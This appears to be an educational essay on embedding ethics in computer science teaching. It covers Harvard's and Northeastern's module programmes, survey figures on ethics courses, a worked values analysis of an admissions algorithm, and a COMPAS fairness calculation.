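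Joint courses are hard to keep going. Universities generally assign a course to one department, and Judith Uchidiuno of Georgia Tech asks how several departments could share a course "collaboratively and equitably". Inviting a guest lecturer is easy, but a permanent arrangement needs support from administrators. If two enthusiasts run the course as a favour, it may end when one of them leaves.

Departments can combine these forms. According to Georgia Tech, Grace Barkhuff's survey of more than 300 educators found strong support for a separate course plus modules in technical classes. Modules can teach students to notice problems wherever they arise, while a term-long course has time for theories and for rehearsing a difficult conversation with a manager. This reasoning is a judgement about design rather than a research finding. Weichert and colleagues list how embedded and stand-alone teaching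 compare, including in their effects on careers, as a question for future research.

### How Embedded EthiCS works at Harvard

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS is the best-known programme of embedded modules. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2019) explain in *Embedded EthiCS* that the programme grew out of student demand for two electives that combined ethics with computer science. In those classes, even students who cared about ethics quickly lost sight of it when working on a technical design. The founders concluded that students needed repeated practice at thinking about both together.

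A philosopher, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow, joins the teaching staff of a computer science course. Ideally the philosopher and the lecturer choose an ethical issue from the course material before term begins, which gives the philosopher time to learn the technical background. They develop the module together. The philosopher then leads one or two class meetings and designs an assignment, which the philosopher, the course's regular assistants or other students may mark. In a programming languages course, for instance, students had already learned to verify that a program meets its technical specification, and in the module they considered what an ethical specification would contain.

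The modules aim to teach students to identify ethical problems in advance, reason about them with ideas from moral philosophy, and communicate the result. These skills cover the first two aims above and some of what a person needs to object. Grosz and colleagues found that modules work best when the computer science lecturer attends and the assignment counts towards the grade, even slightly, because students then see that the lecturer values the subject.

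A module typically takes the lecturer about three hours and the philosopher much longer. One philosopher can handle three or four modules a term, working 14 to 20 hours a week. If a term lasts 14 weeks, that comes to about 50 to 90 hours per module, although repeating an old module should take less time than writing a new one.

Harvard needs money for its teaching assistants and postdoctoral fellows, including senior fellows who can train the others. It also needs administrators to recruit courses and philosophers and to maintain a library of modules. Harvard added the postdoctoral fellows because the philosophy department needs its doctoral students for its own classes, a staffing problem that money alone does not solve. At first, the philosophers were also nervous about the technology, and the computer scientists were nervous about discussing ethics with students.

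The model can grow well beyond a pilot. Harvard began in spring 2017 with one doctoral student who wrote modules for four courses, and had covered 14 courses by spring 2018. The University of Toronto, which credits Harvard as an inspiration, reached 400 students in its first year, 2020. In 2023–24 its courses with ethics modules had nearly 5,000 enrolments, though a student taking two of them presumably counts twice. Toronto's arts and science faculty, its computer science department, a research institute and an outside investor fund the programme.

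### Northeastern's cheaper staffing

A smaller university may not need the philosophy doctoral programme and team of postdocs that Harvard's account describes. Northeastern has no such doctoral programme. In 2021 it gave its modules to Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks, who hold permanent teaching posts shared between philosophy and computer science. According to Kopec and colleagues, the modules take up the equivalent of one course in their teaching load each semester, and they spend the rest of their time on other teaching. That autumn they ran modules using values analysis in seven sections of five courses, with 462 students enrolled at the start. In the AI course, the department's graduate assistants marked the assignments, using a guide that Magnani wrote.

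Northeastern could have offered one stand-alone course for the same teaching load. Its modules lasted at most two sessions, typically of an hour and forty minutes each, so 462 students received up to about 1,500 student-hours of ethics teaching. A class of 40 that met for 40 hours would have received about as much. Northeastern's model spreads the teaching thinly over many more students, without producing more of it per lecturer than a seminar would. This suits the aim of changing a common attitude better than the aim of mastering a theory.

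This is a good reply to the claim that large resources are essential, but the programme was not cheap to set up. It began in 2019 with support from the Mozilla Foundation. Magnani and Ricks had help from a team that has at various times included three postdoctoral researchers, four philosophy lecturers and a research administrator. Northeastern also had the money to create two permanent posts and found people who could teach in both departments. A college with one suitable philosopher could probably copy the model on a smaller scale, but a college with none would have to hire somebody or train its computer scientists.

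### How common each form is

Two figures that often appear in this debate measure different things: 33% of universities require an ethics course, and 38% teach ethics as a stand-alone subject. The 38% figure is easy to misread.

The 33% comes from Weichert and colleagues, who read the degree requirements of 250 universities. Of these, 148 came from a ranking of the world's top 200 for computer science, and the other 102 were research-intensive American universities. They counted only separate courses mainly about the ethical, legal or social side of computing, so a university that taught ethics solely through modules embedded in other courses would appear in their results as offering no ethics teaching.

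| | US public | US private | Outside the US | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |
| Require a computing ethics course | 45.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Offer one but do not require it | 19.9% | 38.5% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| Offer none | 34.9% | 35.9% | 61.9% | 46.4% |

Prestige doesn't seem to help, since 14 of the 26 American universities in the ranking's top 100 offered no such course. The sample leaves out most small colleges. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, drew a random sample of 100 American degree programmes and also counted ethics taught within technical courses. They found that 55% required some ethics. The equivalent figure for the American universities in Weichert and colleagues' sample is 40%. Counting ethics within technical courses may explain only part of the gap, because the two samples are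 so different.

The 38% comes from Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes*. They received replies from 61 universities in 23 European countries in early 2020. The 38% is a share of only the 39 universities that taught computer ethics.

| How the university teaches computer ethics | Universities | Share of the 39 that teach it | Share of all 61 |
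|---|---|---|---|
| Only as a stand-alone course | 15 | 38% | 25% |
| Only within several other courses | 11 | 28% | 18% |
| Both | 13 | 33% | 21% |
| Not at all | 22 | – | 36% |

A quarter of the universities that replied taught ethics only in a stand-alone course. Abdalla and colleagues wrongly repeat the 38% as a share of institutions in general. Even the corrected figure probably overstates how common ethics teaching was, because about 60% of the universities approached did not reply, and those with no ethics teaching had less reason to. The survey also does not separate modules taught by a visiting philosopher from ethics taught by the technical lecturer, and neither survey counts joint courses.

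Stavrakakis and colleagues also found that about half of the 39 universities taught no more than five hours of ethics a semester. Among the 22 universities that taught none, 73% blamed lack of time and the same share blamed lack of available staff, while only 14% agreed that ethics was not that important. Such universities need an inexpensive way to staff ethics teaching more than they need another argument that ethics matters.

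### Are short modules tokenism?

Rea and colleagues warn that accreditation encourages departments to add a little ethics to courses that otherwise ignore it. Students may infer that even a poorly run discussion of ethics is enough. On this view, a bad module not only wastes time but also teaches students that ethics is a formality.

Grosz and colleagues agree that no single module will produce an ethically minded designer. They hypothesise that the effect builds up as students meet modules throughout the curriculum, and say that testing this needs years of follow-up. The number of modules needed would also have to be measured. Their reply works for a coordinated programme in which the assignments count and the lecturers take part, but not for a department that only books one guest speaker before an accreditation visit. Separate courses can be token gestures too, especially if they consist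 of a lecture to hundreds of students that is never followed up.

### Does individual morality crowd out politics?

Many ethics classes ask what a conscientious engineer should do. Ferdman and Ratti object that some of these questions are not for engineers to decide. Suppose a team's self-driving car software is worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. The engineers have a professional duty to notice this and reduce the problem. But a society decides collectively, through its institutions, how self-driving cars in general should behave on public roads. A class that treats both questions as matters of personal conscience may teach students that they are entitled to settle the second one themselves.

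Their solution is to plan each module in three parts. The ethical part sets the habits students should form, the moral part deals with their own conduct, and the political part covers power, legitimate disagreement and what members of a community owe one another. This would suit Widder's engineers, who worried about how other people would use their products but could do little about it as individuals. It also makes a short module more crowded. A department with only two sessions may do better to use them for students' own conduct and teach the politics in a separate or joint course, where students have time to learn how a regulator or a standards body works.

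### Should computer scientists teach ethics alone?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei reviewed AI ethics syllabuses in *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021). As Weichert and colleagues summarise it, they argue that teaching aimed at individual morality does not noticeably change how students do research or build applications. They also think that hurried ethics courses encourage engineers to see themselves as solitary saviours. Their main complaint is that when computer science departments teach ethics by themselves, computer scientists come to claim social expertise they do not have in any depth. Raji and colleagues want the teaching to include more law and policy and to be more open to people outside technology.

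The European figures suggest that the complaint has some basis. Among the universities that taught computer ethics, 72% had ethics teachers with a background in computer science, compared with 44% for ethics, 31% for philosophy, 23% for law and 15% for sociology. Universities could name several backgrounds, so many of those computer scientists may have had colleagues from other fields. In Barkhuff's survey, educators preferred mixed teams, although computer science staff typically do the teaching.

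Embedded modules answer part of the objection, because a trained philosopher writes and teaches them. But philosophy is only one of the missing disciplines. A philosopher can explain theories of wrongful discrimination to a machine-learning class without knowing how a rejected applicant would bring a complaint, or what it is like to be that applicant. A joint course with law or sociology comes closer to what Raji and colleagues want. Where that is impossible, a lecturer can invite a discrimination lawyer for an afternoon. Computer scientists should still share the teaching, because their absence would give students further reason to think that ethics is somebody else's job.

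### Is there room in theory courses?

Theory of computing is the hardest case for anyone who wants ethics in every course. It deals with abstract models of computation, which problems a computer can solve, and how much time and memory they take. In the position paper *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) classified Harvard's modules from 2017 to 2023 and found none in such a course. The nearest were in subjects like cryptography and algorithms. Some lecturers may teach ethics in theory courses without publishing about it, since 24% of respondents in the European survey reported some ethics teaching in theoretical computer science or neighbouring topics.

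Dougherty answers the objection that theory is too abstract by arguing that abstraction means choosing what to keep and what to discard. Theory students learn to reduce one problem to another, which means translating it so that a solution to the second also solves the first. A company that sells hiring software in effect claims to have reduced hiring to classification, and students can ask what the translation left out. Dougherty also answers the objection that theorems are value-free by pointing to results that ethical concerns prompted, such as proofs that certain definitions of fairness conflict.

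The third objection is lack of time. Dougherty admits that theory courses are crowded, but machine-learning courses are crowded too and still include ethics. A lecturer could spend fifteen minutes on the implications of a theorem after proving it, or add a short written commentary to an existing exercise, which takes no class time. These suggestions show that some ethics can fit into a theory course, but Dougherty has no data on whether fifteen minutes teaches students anything, and a department that relied on it would again face the charge of tokenism.

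The proposal is also demanding to teach. One of Dougherty's examples is Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. Dougherty wants students to use the theorem against companies that promise total guarantees from content moderation or from checks on an AI system's behaviour. But moderation software mostly checks posts, which are not programs, so the theorem does not directly apply. The theorem does rule out a perfect checker for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A lecturer who did not make that distinction clear would teach students to reject some true claims.

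## Building and running one ethics module

Lecturers in applied AI have an easier start than theorists, because their course material is full of decisions that affect people. Northeastern's module for its undergraduate course Foundations of Artificial Intelligence is a useful model, since Kopec and colleagues describe each activity and give rough timings. Magnani taught both of its 100-minute sessions.

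### Choosing a topic, an aim and a case

A technical topic suits an ethics module if two correct solutions to the same problem can treat people differently. Priority queues are a good example because they are data structures that serve the most important item first, and somebody has to decide what counts as important. At Virginia Tech, Farghally, Seyam and Ellis pair the topic with readings on discrimination in organ donation queues and on businesses that serve higher-paying customers first (*Embedded Ethics in CS*, 2025). Their pairing of algorithm analysis with carbon emissions is weaker. Students learn that quicksort causes fewer emissions than bubble sort, but quicksort is usually faster too, so they give up nothing by choosing it.

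Some lecturers cannot think of an ethical question to pair with their computing topic. One respondent in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* doubted that any computing topic was free of ethical questions, but had not come up with one for their own class. The University of Toronto's *Modules* is a good source of pairings, and other universities may adapt its materials. For example, it pairs machine learning with the objectives of recommender systems, and software design with accessibility for disabled users.

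A module this short has room for one or two aims, and each should describe something a marker can check in students' written work. Toronto's team wrote two separate modules about pandemic apps, one on ethical trade-offs and the other on how to justify an ethical position (University of Toronto, *Publications and Presentations*). Northeastern's module covers the moral and social questions that arise when AI takes part in human decisions, which is too broad an aim to mark. Its sessions suggest two narrower aims: students should be able to list whom a system affects and where those people's interests conflict, and to trace a biased result to its source. *Ethics*, the lecture notes for a Northeastern programming course, adds a harder aim for later, that students find privacy problems without being prompted. Students who notice a conflict only when prompted have not yet developed much moral sensitivity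 in Rest's sense.

The case should give students something to disagree about. For a Harvard seminar, Goetze (2023), in *Value-Sensitive Design*, chose a social media platform that nudges users away from toxic posts, partly because companies were already building such features. Northeastern starts with the more fanciful crash dilemmas of the Moral Machine. A self-driving car might, for instance, have to either stay in its lane and kill two jaywalkers or swerve and kill one person crossing legally. These dilemmas make a good opening exercise because students can answer in seconds and then find a neighbour who disagrees. But engineers rarely face such choices. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, object that many ethics modules rely on rare disasters, so students see morality as an occasional concern instead of part of ordinary design work. Northeastern reduces this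 problem by quickly moving on to criticism of the Moral Machine itself.

### The first session: from crash dilemmas to stakeholders

Students work through the dilemmas in small groups and pick out the features that seem to matter morally, such as how many people would die or who was breaking the law. The class then compares answers, and Magnani introduces the difference between *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people believe is right, and *normative* ethics, the study of what is right.

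Even if 80% of players would rather hit the jaywalkers, it wouldn't follow that a car should treat jaywalking as a reason to kill someone. The website's players may also differ from the people who use the road. Vu wanted students to build such preferences into their algorithms, whereas Magnani's students discuss whether anyone should do so.

Magnani then presents value sensitive design, a method for taking ethical values into account throughout the design of a technology, as a different approach to programming the car. A short lecture explains how to identify the people a system affects, what each has at stake and where their interests conflict. The list of affected people soon goes beyond the potential victims in the Moral Machine and might include passengers, cyclists, and taxi drivers who could lose their jobs.

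Next, the class suggests technical or policy measures to ease the conflicts, and criticises those proposals. For example, if passengers want short journeys and pedestrians want slow traffic, a student might propose a lower top speed near schools. The class ends the session by discussing how widespread use of self-driving cars could change institutions and habits.

### The second session: where bias comes from

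In the second session, students learn that bias can come from an institution's goals, from the designer's own assumptions, or from training data that record past injustice. In small groups, they then look for the likely sources of bias in real systems, predict the harm, and identify social or historical conditions that could make it worse. The systems include facial recognition and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of neglect to investigate. With the screening tool, students might notice that families who rely on public services leave more official records than families who pay for private help. The class spends the last 40 minutes discussing what the groups found.

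Northeastern's other sessions divide the time very differently, as does Goetze's.

| Session | Lecture | Group work | Class discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI, first session | 30 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Foundations of AI, second session | 15 min | 45 min | 40 min |
| Data mining and machine learning, first session | 40 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| Data mining and machine learning, second session | 60 min | 10 min | 30 min |
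| Goetze's Harvard seminar | 15 min | 20 min | 35 min, then 5 min to wrap up |

Kopec and colleagues pooled the survey answers from all their courses, so their results cannot show which balance works best. Goetze thought the group exercise was a better use of time than a lecture, and dropped a second activity because the discussion ran long. But these were doctoral students who had done the reading, and Goetze warns that undergraduates can't be relied on to do the same. In *Value Analysis Design*, Ricks (2023) admits that Northeastern's modules pack a lot into one or two sessions and use a lot of jargon. Ricks suggests moving the introduction to a recorded video, though undergraduates who skip readings may skip videos too.

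Ricks now recommends holding the module's two sessions within a week, ideally in the first month of the course. One section of Foundations of AI had them back to back, while the other had them a month apart. Late modules compete with final projects and exams for students' time. At Virginia Tech, fewer than half the students in two courses thought the last ethics assignment of term had improved their reasoning, and Farghally and colleagues suspect deadlines were the reason.

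### How to carry out a values analysis

At the end of the second session, each student chooses an AI application, such as an autonomous weapon or a domestic robot, and carries out a values analysis of it at home. The work should take about an hour and forms part of the following week's ordinary problem set. Ricks teaches the procedure in five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects.
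2. Identify the values at stake for each of them.
3. Find the places where serving one value means giving up some of another.
4. Decide which values take priority, and which are "red lines" that the design must not cross.
5. Repeat the steps when new information arrives or circumstances change.

*Intro to Value Sensitive Design* (Basl, Sandler and Wilson, 2019), the slides for an earlier version of the Northeastern teaching, explains how to do the harder parts. Direct stakeholders include the people who commission, build or use a system. Indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it, like a pedestrian near a self-driving car. For each conflict, students should look for a solution that suits both sides before accepting a trade-off, and should consider social remedies as well as technical ones. For instance, if a system will eliminate jobs, the employer could offer a retraining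 programme alongside it.

Students should have to give a moral reason for excluding a stakeholder from their analysis. In their slides, Basl and colleagues tell students to ignore stakeholders whose goals are illegal or unethical, such as cyber criminals who object to better security. But the stakeholders in an imaginary dating app in *Ethics* include people whose governments criminalise their sexual orientation. Ignoring them because their goals are illegal where they live would leave out the people whom a data leak could hurt most.

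### A finished example: university admissions

Northeastern's data mining course assigned group homework on a hypothetical admissions algorithm. The answer below uses invented details, but roughly this length would be reasonable for an hour's work.

A university receives 20,000 applications a year. It wants a program that uses former students' records to predict how likely each applicant is to finish a degree. The program would automatically reject the 8,000 applications with the lowest scores, and staff would read the rest. One of its inputs is the number of advanced courses each applicant took at school.

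| Who is affected | What they value | How the program affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The university (direct) | Students who finish their degrees | More may finish, if past records are a good guide |
| Admissions staff (direct) | Time, professional judgement | They read 8,000 fewer applications but cannot catch mistakes among them |
| Applicants from small schools (indirect) | A fair hearing | Their schools offer few advanced courses, which lowers their scores |
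| Former students (indirect) | Privacy | The program learns from records they supplied for another purpose |
| School teachers (indirect) | Freedom to advise pupils well | If many universities buy the program, teachers may steer pupils towards courses that raise the score |

Applicants count as indirect stakeholders because they don't operate the program, although it affects them more than anyone. "Indirect" does not mean less important.

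The university wants accurate predictions, and applicants from small schools want credit for what they did with the opportunities they had. Suppose one applicant took both advanced courses offered at a small school, and another took four of the twelve at a large one. The program ranks the second applicant higher. That applicant may be better prepared, so the conflict is more than a bug in the program.

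As a technical response, the designers could replace the number of advanced courses an applicant took with the share of available ones taken. The first applicant then has 100% and the second 33%. The new measure may predict completion less well, so the university would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, or pay for extra teaching in the first year. The designers would also need a rule for schools that offer no advanced courses.

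As a social response, the university could make it a red line that no application is rejected unread. At ten minutes each, reading the 8,000 low-scoring applications would take about 1,330 hours. A quicker compromise would be to read only those from schools with few advanced courses, which would take 250 hours if there were 1,500 of them. Readers should not see the score, since it might sway them.

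A student could also conclude that the university should not build the program. Northeastern's data mining module covers the argument for rejecting some predictive software even if its predictions are perfect. If the university did build the program, it would also have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, as with the reoffending score.

### Writing the marking rubric

The graduate assistants who marked Northeastern's homework were computer scientists, so they needed a guide that did not assume any training in philosophy. A rubric for the admissions exercise could look like this:

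| Part of the answer | Few marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | "Users and the university" | Includes someone who never uses the program and explains how it affects them |
| Values | "Fairness" | Says what fairness would mean for a particular group of applicants |
| Conflict | "Efficiency versus ethics" | Names two parties who cannot both have what they want, and explains why |
| Responses | "Add human oversight" | Proposes two changes that address the stated conflict, and gives the cost of each |

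Rubrics can easily reward the wrong things. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) describes a compulsory first-year computing course with two short ethics essays. In 2024 and 2025, ethical reasoning earned one of the seven points. The other six were for clarity, organisation, evidence, referencing, disclosure of AI use and length, so an essay with no ethical reasoning could still score six. The 2026 version requires a clear position, at least two stakeholders and a counterargument. The counterargument requirement is worth borrowing because students have to understand a conflict to argue the other side well.

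A marker using a rubric also cannot tell whether students did their own thinking, because a chatbot can fill in a stakeholder table in seconds, and probably well. To find out what the students can do, a lecturer could ask each of them to defend one row of the table in class.

### Three ways students avoid the question

Some students treat the law as the whole of ethics. In the admissions exercise, they write only that the program complies with data protection and discrimination law. The marker can ask what they would recommend if the law allowed every option, as it often does. In the example above, both responses could be legal, and so could doing nothing. The second session of Northeastern's data mining module opens with a discussion of how legal and moral standards of fairness differ.

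Others answer with slogans such as "be transparent" or "put people first". A quick check is to replace the admissions program with a dating app. If the sentence still makes sense, the student has probably said nothing specific to admissions. Basl and colleagues have a good exercise for this, in which they take a simple principle, such as an absolute commitment to free speech on a social network, and follow its consequences. Trolls and extremists overrun the site, other users leave, and in the end fewer people can speak freely. Technically minded students may turn a slogan into a formula that gives fairness a weight of 0.6 and efficiency 0.4, but the hard part is justifying those weights.

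Students also leave the problem to someone later in the process, writing that "compliance will review the system" or that "a human will make the final decision" without saying who, when, or with what information. Basl and colleagues ask teams to identify the points where they themselves can intervene, such as the choice of inputs.

However, a lecturer who pushes this too far will teach students that everything depends on designers, a risk that Ricks acknowledges. Sometimes another person should decide. The social response in the admissions example relies on staff to read applications, but it specifies which ones they read and how long that takes, and it hides the score from them.

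### Why good assignments are hard to write

Students' weak answers are sometimes the lecturer's fault. *Designing Ethically-Integrated Assignments* (2023), a team's study of its own attempts to write homework that combined ethics with technical work, identifies four difficulties: finding an ethical context, keeping the technical focus, getting students to think both ethically and technically, and making the assignment practical for a class. The study draws on one team's design experience and doesn't compare how much students learned, but all four difficulties arise in the admissions exercise.

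Finding the context is easy for a lecturer who teaches prediction, but much harder for one who teaches sorting. The exercise can also lose its technical focus, because a student could complete the whole table without knowing how the program makes its predictions. A lecturer could prevent this by supplying a small dataset and asking how the scores change when the program uses the share of courses instead of the number. But then some students will do the calculation and forget the applicants. Each addition also makes the exercise take longer to complete and mark, which matters in a class of several hundred.

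Even a well-designed question may not show how a student reached an answer. Brown, South and Wiese (2022), in *The Shortest Path to Ethics in AI*, asked students to define a safer way of choosing a route for a driver with a medical condition, and then to give the best route on a small map. They could not tell whether students had calculated the route by their own method or just picked one that looked safe on the map. They plan to ask separately for the route the student would recommend and the route the calculation produces. In the admissions exercise, the equivalent would be to ask which of two applicants the student would admit and which one the revised program would select.

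### Role-play and AI discussion partners

A values analysis can become form-filling, with students guessing what a rejected applicant would want. In a role-play, someone has to speak for the applicant and answer objections. The Mozilla Foundation's *Curriculum Library* includes a role-play from Georgia Tech in which students play stakeholders at a committee meeting and decide whether to introduce self-driving buses. Role-play takes a lot of organising, though, and a lecturer with fifteen groups cannot chair them all.

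Seo and colleagues tried giving part of that job to AI. They put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into 15 groups of three. Each group held a typed discussion with three AI participants and an AI chair, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. The AI participants played students with different ethical outlooks: one stressed care for marginalized people, another stressed duties and principles, and the third stressed practicality. The students knew which participants were AI.

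The groups acted as the engineers of a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They used Judgment Call, a game that helps product teams at technology companies find ethical problems. In four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each, players list the stakeholders, write reviews of the product as one of them, identify the worst problems the reviews raise, and propose solutions.

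Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session by saying how much they agreed with certain statements, for example that product design can unintentionally disadvantage some groups. Their ratings rose, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, where 0.8 counts as large. But the study had no control group, and students gave their second ratings right after a session on these topics, so the gains could have come from the game, from talking to each other, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

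Seo and colleagues explain that a fair control group was hard to design, since replacing three AI participants with three people changes several things at once. This makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the AI, but that matters less to a lecturer whose practical alternative is a table of six students and who wants to know which arrangement works better.

Students in the study rated their human peers higher than the AI participants for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their own thinking. The AI participants agreed too readily. They tended to object only to extreme claims, such as that engineers need not care about ethics, so students did not get the arguments they had expected. Still, the AI sometimes helped by asking what a person would have been embarrassed to ask. When one student listed a "data manager" as a stakeholder without much thought, an AI participant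 asked what that meant, and the student realised that such a manager could misuse the recordings.

Students also addressed 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AI, compared with the 60% expected if they had chosen among the other participants at random. Several said that questioning a classmate felt riskier because it might seem confrontational. This is a serious drawback for ethics teaching in particular because, as Bebeau noted about novices, confronting a colleague takes practice, and students who take every awkward question to an AI don't get that practice. Seo and colleagues suggest requiring students to respond to at least one human before they turn to the AI, and programming the AI to argue back, but they have not yet tested either change.

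## Setting a technical assignment that contains an ethical choice

Students can finish a values analysis without working on the system itself. Some teachers therefore build the ethical question into a programming or mathematics exercise. In Stanford's CS181, for example, students saw how bias can emerge in a decision-making algorithm. Mehran Sahami, who helped create the course, wanted students to grapple with philosophy and policy while "grounding them in code" (Stanford News, 2019).

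### Why replace an essay with code?

Students may agree that ethics matters and still not count it as part of the job. According to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Uncovering Ethical Concerns in Programming*, 85% of students on the first day of a Georgetown University programming class agreed that computer scientists have a duty to consider the social impact of their work. But 48% agreed that they have done their job if their program works and is maintainable. A course that marks code only on whether it runs, and leaves ethics to a separate essay, gives those students little reason to change their minds.

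Technical assignments also take little work to introduce. Fiesler, Friske and colleagues rewrote existing homework at the University of Colorado Boulder to teach the same techniques in an ethical setting (*Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes*, 2021). In one exercise, students practise working with lists by scoring fictional university applicants on grades, test results and "demonstrated interest". They then look for applicants the formula disadvantages, such as one who scores zero for interest because they have no computer at home. One course of about 700 students replaced two of its eight assignments with rewritten versions. Of the 135 students who answered a survey, 33% said they had learned more from the admissions exercise than from their other assignments, and 10% said they had learned less.

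The technical teaching can benefit too. In the safest-route exercise by Brown and colleagues, students had to choose and modify an algorithm instead of just running one, so the lecturer saw a different aspect of their understanding.

The Colorado teachers noticed one serious drawback: students who struggled with the code paid less attention to the ethics. They recommend starting with assignments that students usually find manageable.

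### A choice the mathematics leaves open

One Colorado student wrote that the admissions exercise had no ethical implications for the programmer, who was just following instructions. Fiesler and colleagues concluded that they should explain responsibility better. But the student had a point, because the assignment gave students the weight for each factor. A better version would have students choose and defend the weights.

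A useful test is whether two students who make no technical mistakes could still submit different answers, and whether the difference would matter to the people affected. Summarising a debate is good preparation, but it does not pass this test because a student can do it without taking a side. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023), for example, has students download ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the bail-scoring program, and summarise the argument over algorithmic fairness. The Harvard machine-learning module described in *Embedded EthiCS* does pass. Students design a hiring algorithm that should reduce disparities between groups and also have good effects on the labour market, and then defend their design.

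Students can help find topics. For *This Applies to the Real World*, Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023) ran focus groups in which students helped turn the technology controversies that affected them most into ideas for assignments.

### What the two sides said about COMPAS

COMPAS is a good subject because both sides of the dispute calculated correctly. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. It found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white defendants, and rated black reoffenders low risk about half as often as white reoffenders. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, grouped defendants by their rating and showed that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for black and white defendants.

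Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out four measures of fairness and checks three of them against ProPublica's data.

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The chance of reoffending among people with the same score | Roughly passes |
| Predictive parity | The share of high-risk ratings that prove correct | Passes if the cut-off for "high risk" is 4 or above on the ten-point scale |
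| Error rate balance | The share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the share of reoffenders rated low risk | Fails |
| Statistical parity | The share of people rated high risk | Not checked, as Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime |

Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed at a higher one. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

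### Working the example

An assignment can use round, invented numbers to show why the two sides disagreed. Suppose a county is considering a score that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Students get two groups of 1,000 people and four definitions:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group who reoffend. It is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It is 70% in both groups.
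- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. It is 30% in both groups.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. Students have to work this out.

In group A, 500 people reoffend. The score misses 30% of them and flags the other 350. Those 350 make up 70% of the group's flags, so the group has 500 flags, of which 150 are false alarms. The same steps give 210 correct flags and 90 false alarms in group B.

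| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, missed | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 12.9% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The hypothetical score used to test Vu's guarantee of neutrality had the same kind of gap.

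Students then show that neither gap is an accident of the numbers. Call the base rate *p* and the size of the group *N*.

1. The group contains *N* × *p* reoffenders, so the score correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. At 70% precision, that is 3 false alarms for every 7 correct flags.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

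The result is the relation that Chouldechova uses:

**FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)**

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only the first bracket can differ, and it grows with the base rate. The group that reoffends more must then have the higher false positive rate, with two exceptions. If the score produces no false positives, the rate is zero in both groups, even if the score misses some reoffenders. The rates can also match if every flag is wrong, but then the score is useless. If the base rates are equal, the false positive rates are equal too.

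Students can apply the relation to COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants.

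### What the student has to argue

The relation shows that the county must give something up, but it doesn't determine what. Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust a score, and students can work out what each would mean in the county's case.

| What the county keeps equal | What differs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | FPR is 30% in A and 12.9% in B | The original score |
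| Precision and false positive rate | FNR is 70% in A and 30% in B | The score misses 350 reoffenders in A instead of 150 |
| Both error rates, at 30% | Precision is 70% in A and 50% in B | The score raises 210 false alarms in B instead of 90 |

Equalising both error rates at 30% would wrongly flag another 120 people in group B without helping anyone in group A. A student who values equality in itself has to say whether it justifies these extra errors. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may still be the best approach in some cases, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Allowing even a small difference in precision makes a wide range of error rates possible, so a student could propose a compromise not in the table.

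The student also has to decide which error matters more, and to whom. If a flag means 30 extra days in jail before trial, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of nine extra days there in group A and just under four in group B. When the score fails to flag a reoffender, most of the harm falls on the victim of the next crime, who may well belong to the reoffender's group.

Weighing the harm of each error helps, but it doesn't settle the choice. Keeping precision and false positive rates equal would spare group A about 86 false alarms but add 200 missed reoffenders. That reduces the total harm only if a false alarm is more than 2.3 times as bad as a miss. By the estimates that Chouldechova cites, a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so the total harm would rise. A student could accept those estimates and still object that the state should not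 jail one person to prevent a crime by another.

Finally, the student has to say whether the county should use the score at all. Chouldechova cites a large literature finding that such tools tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement, so rejecting the score might leave defendants with a worse alternative. A careful student would want to know the judges' error rates for each group.

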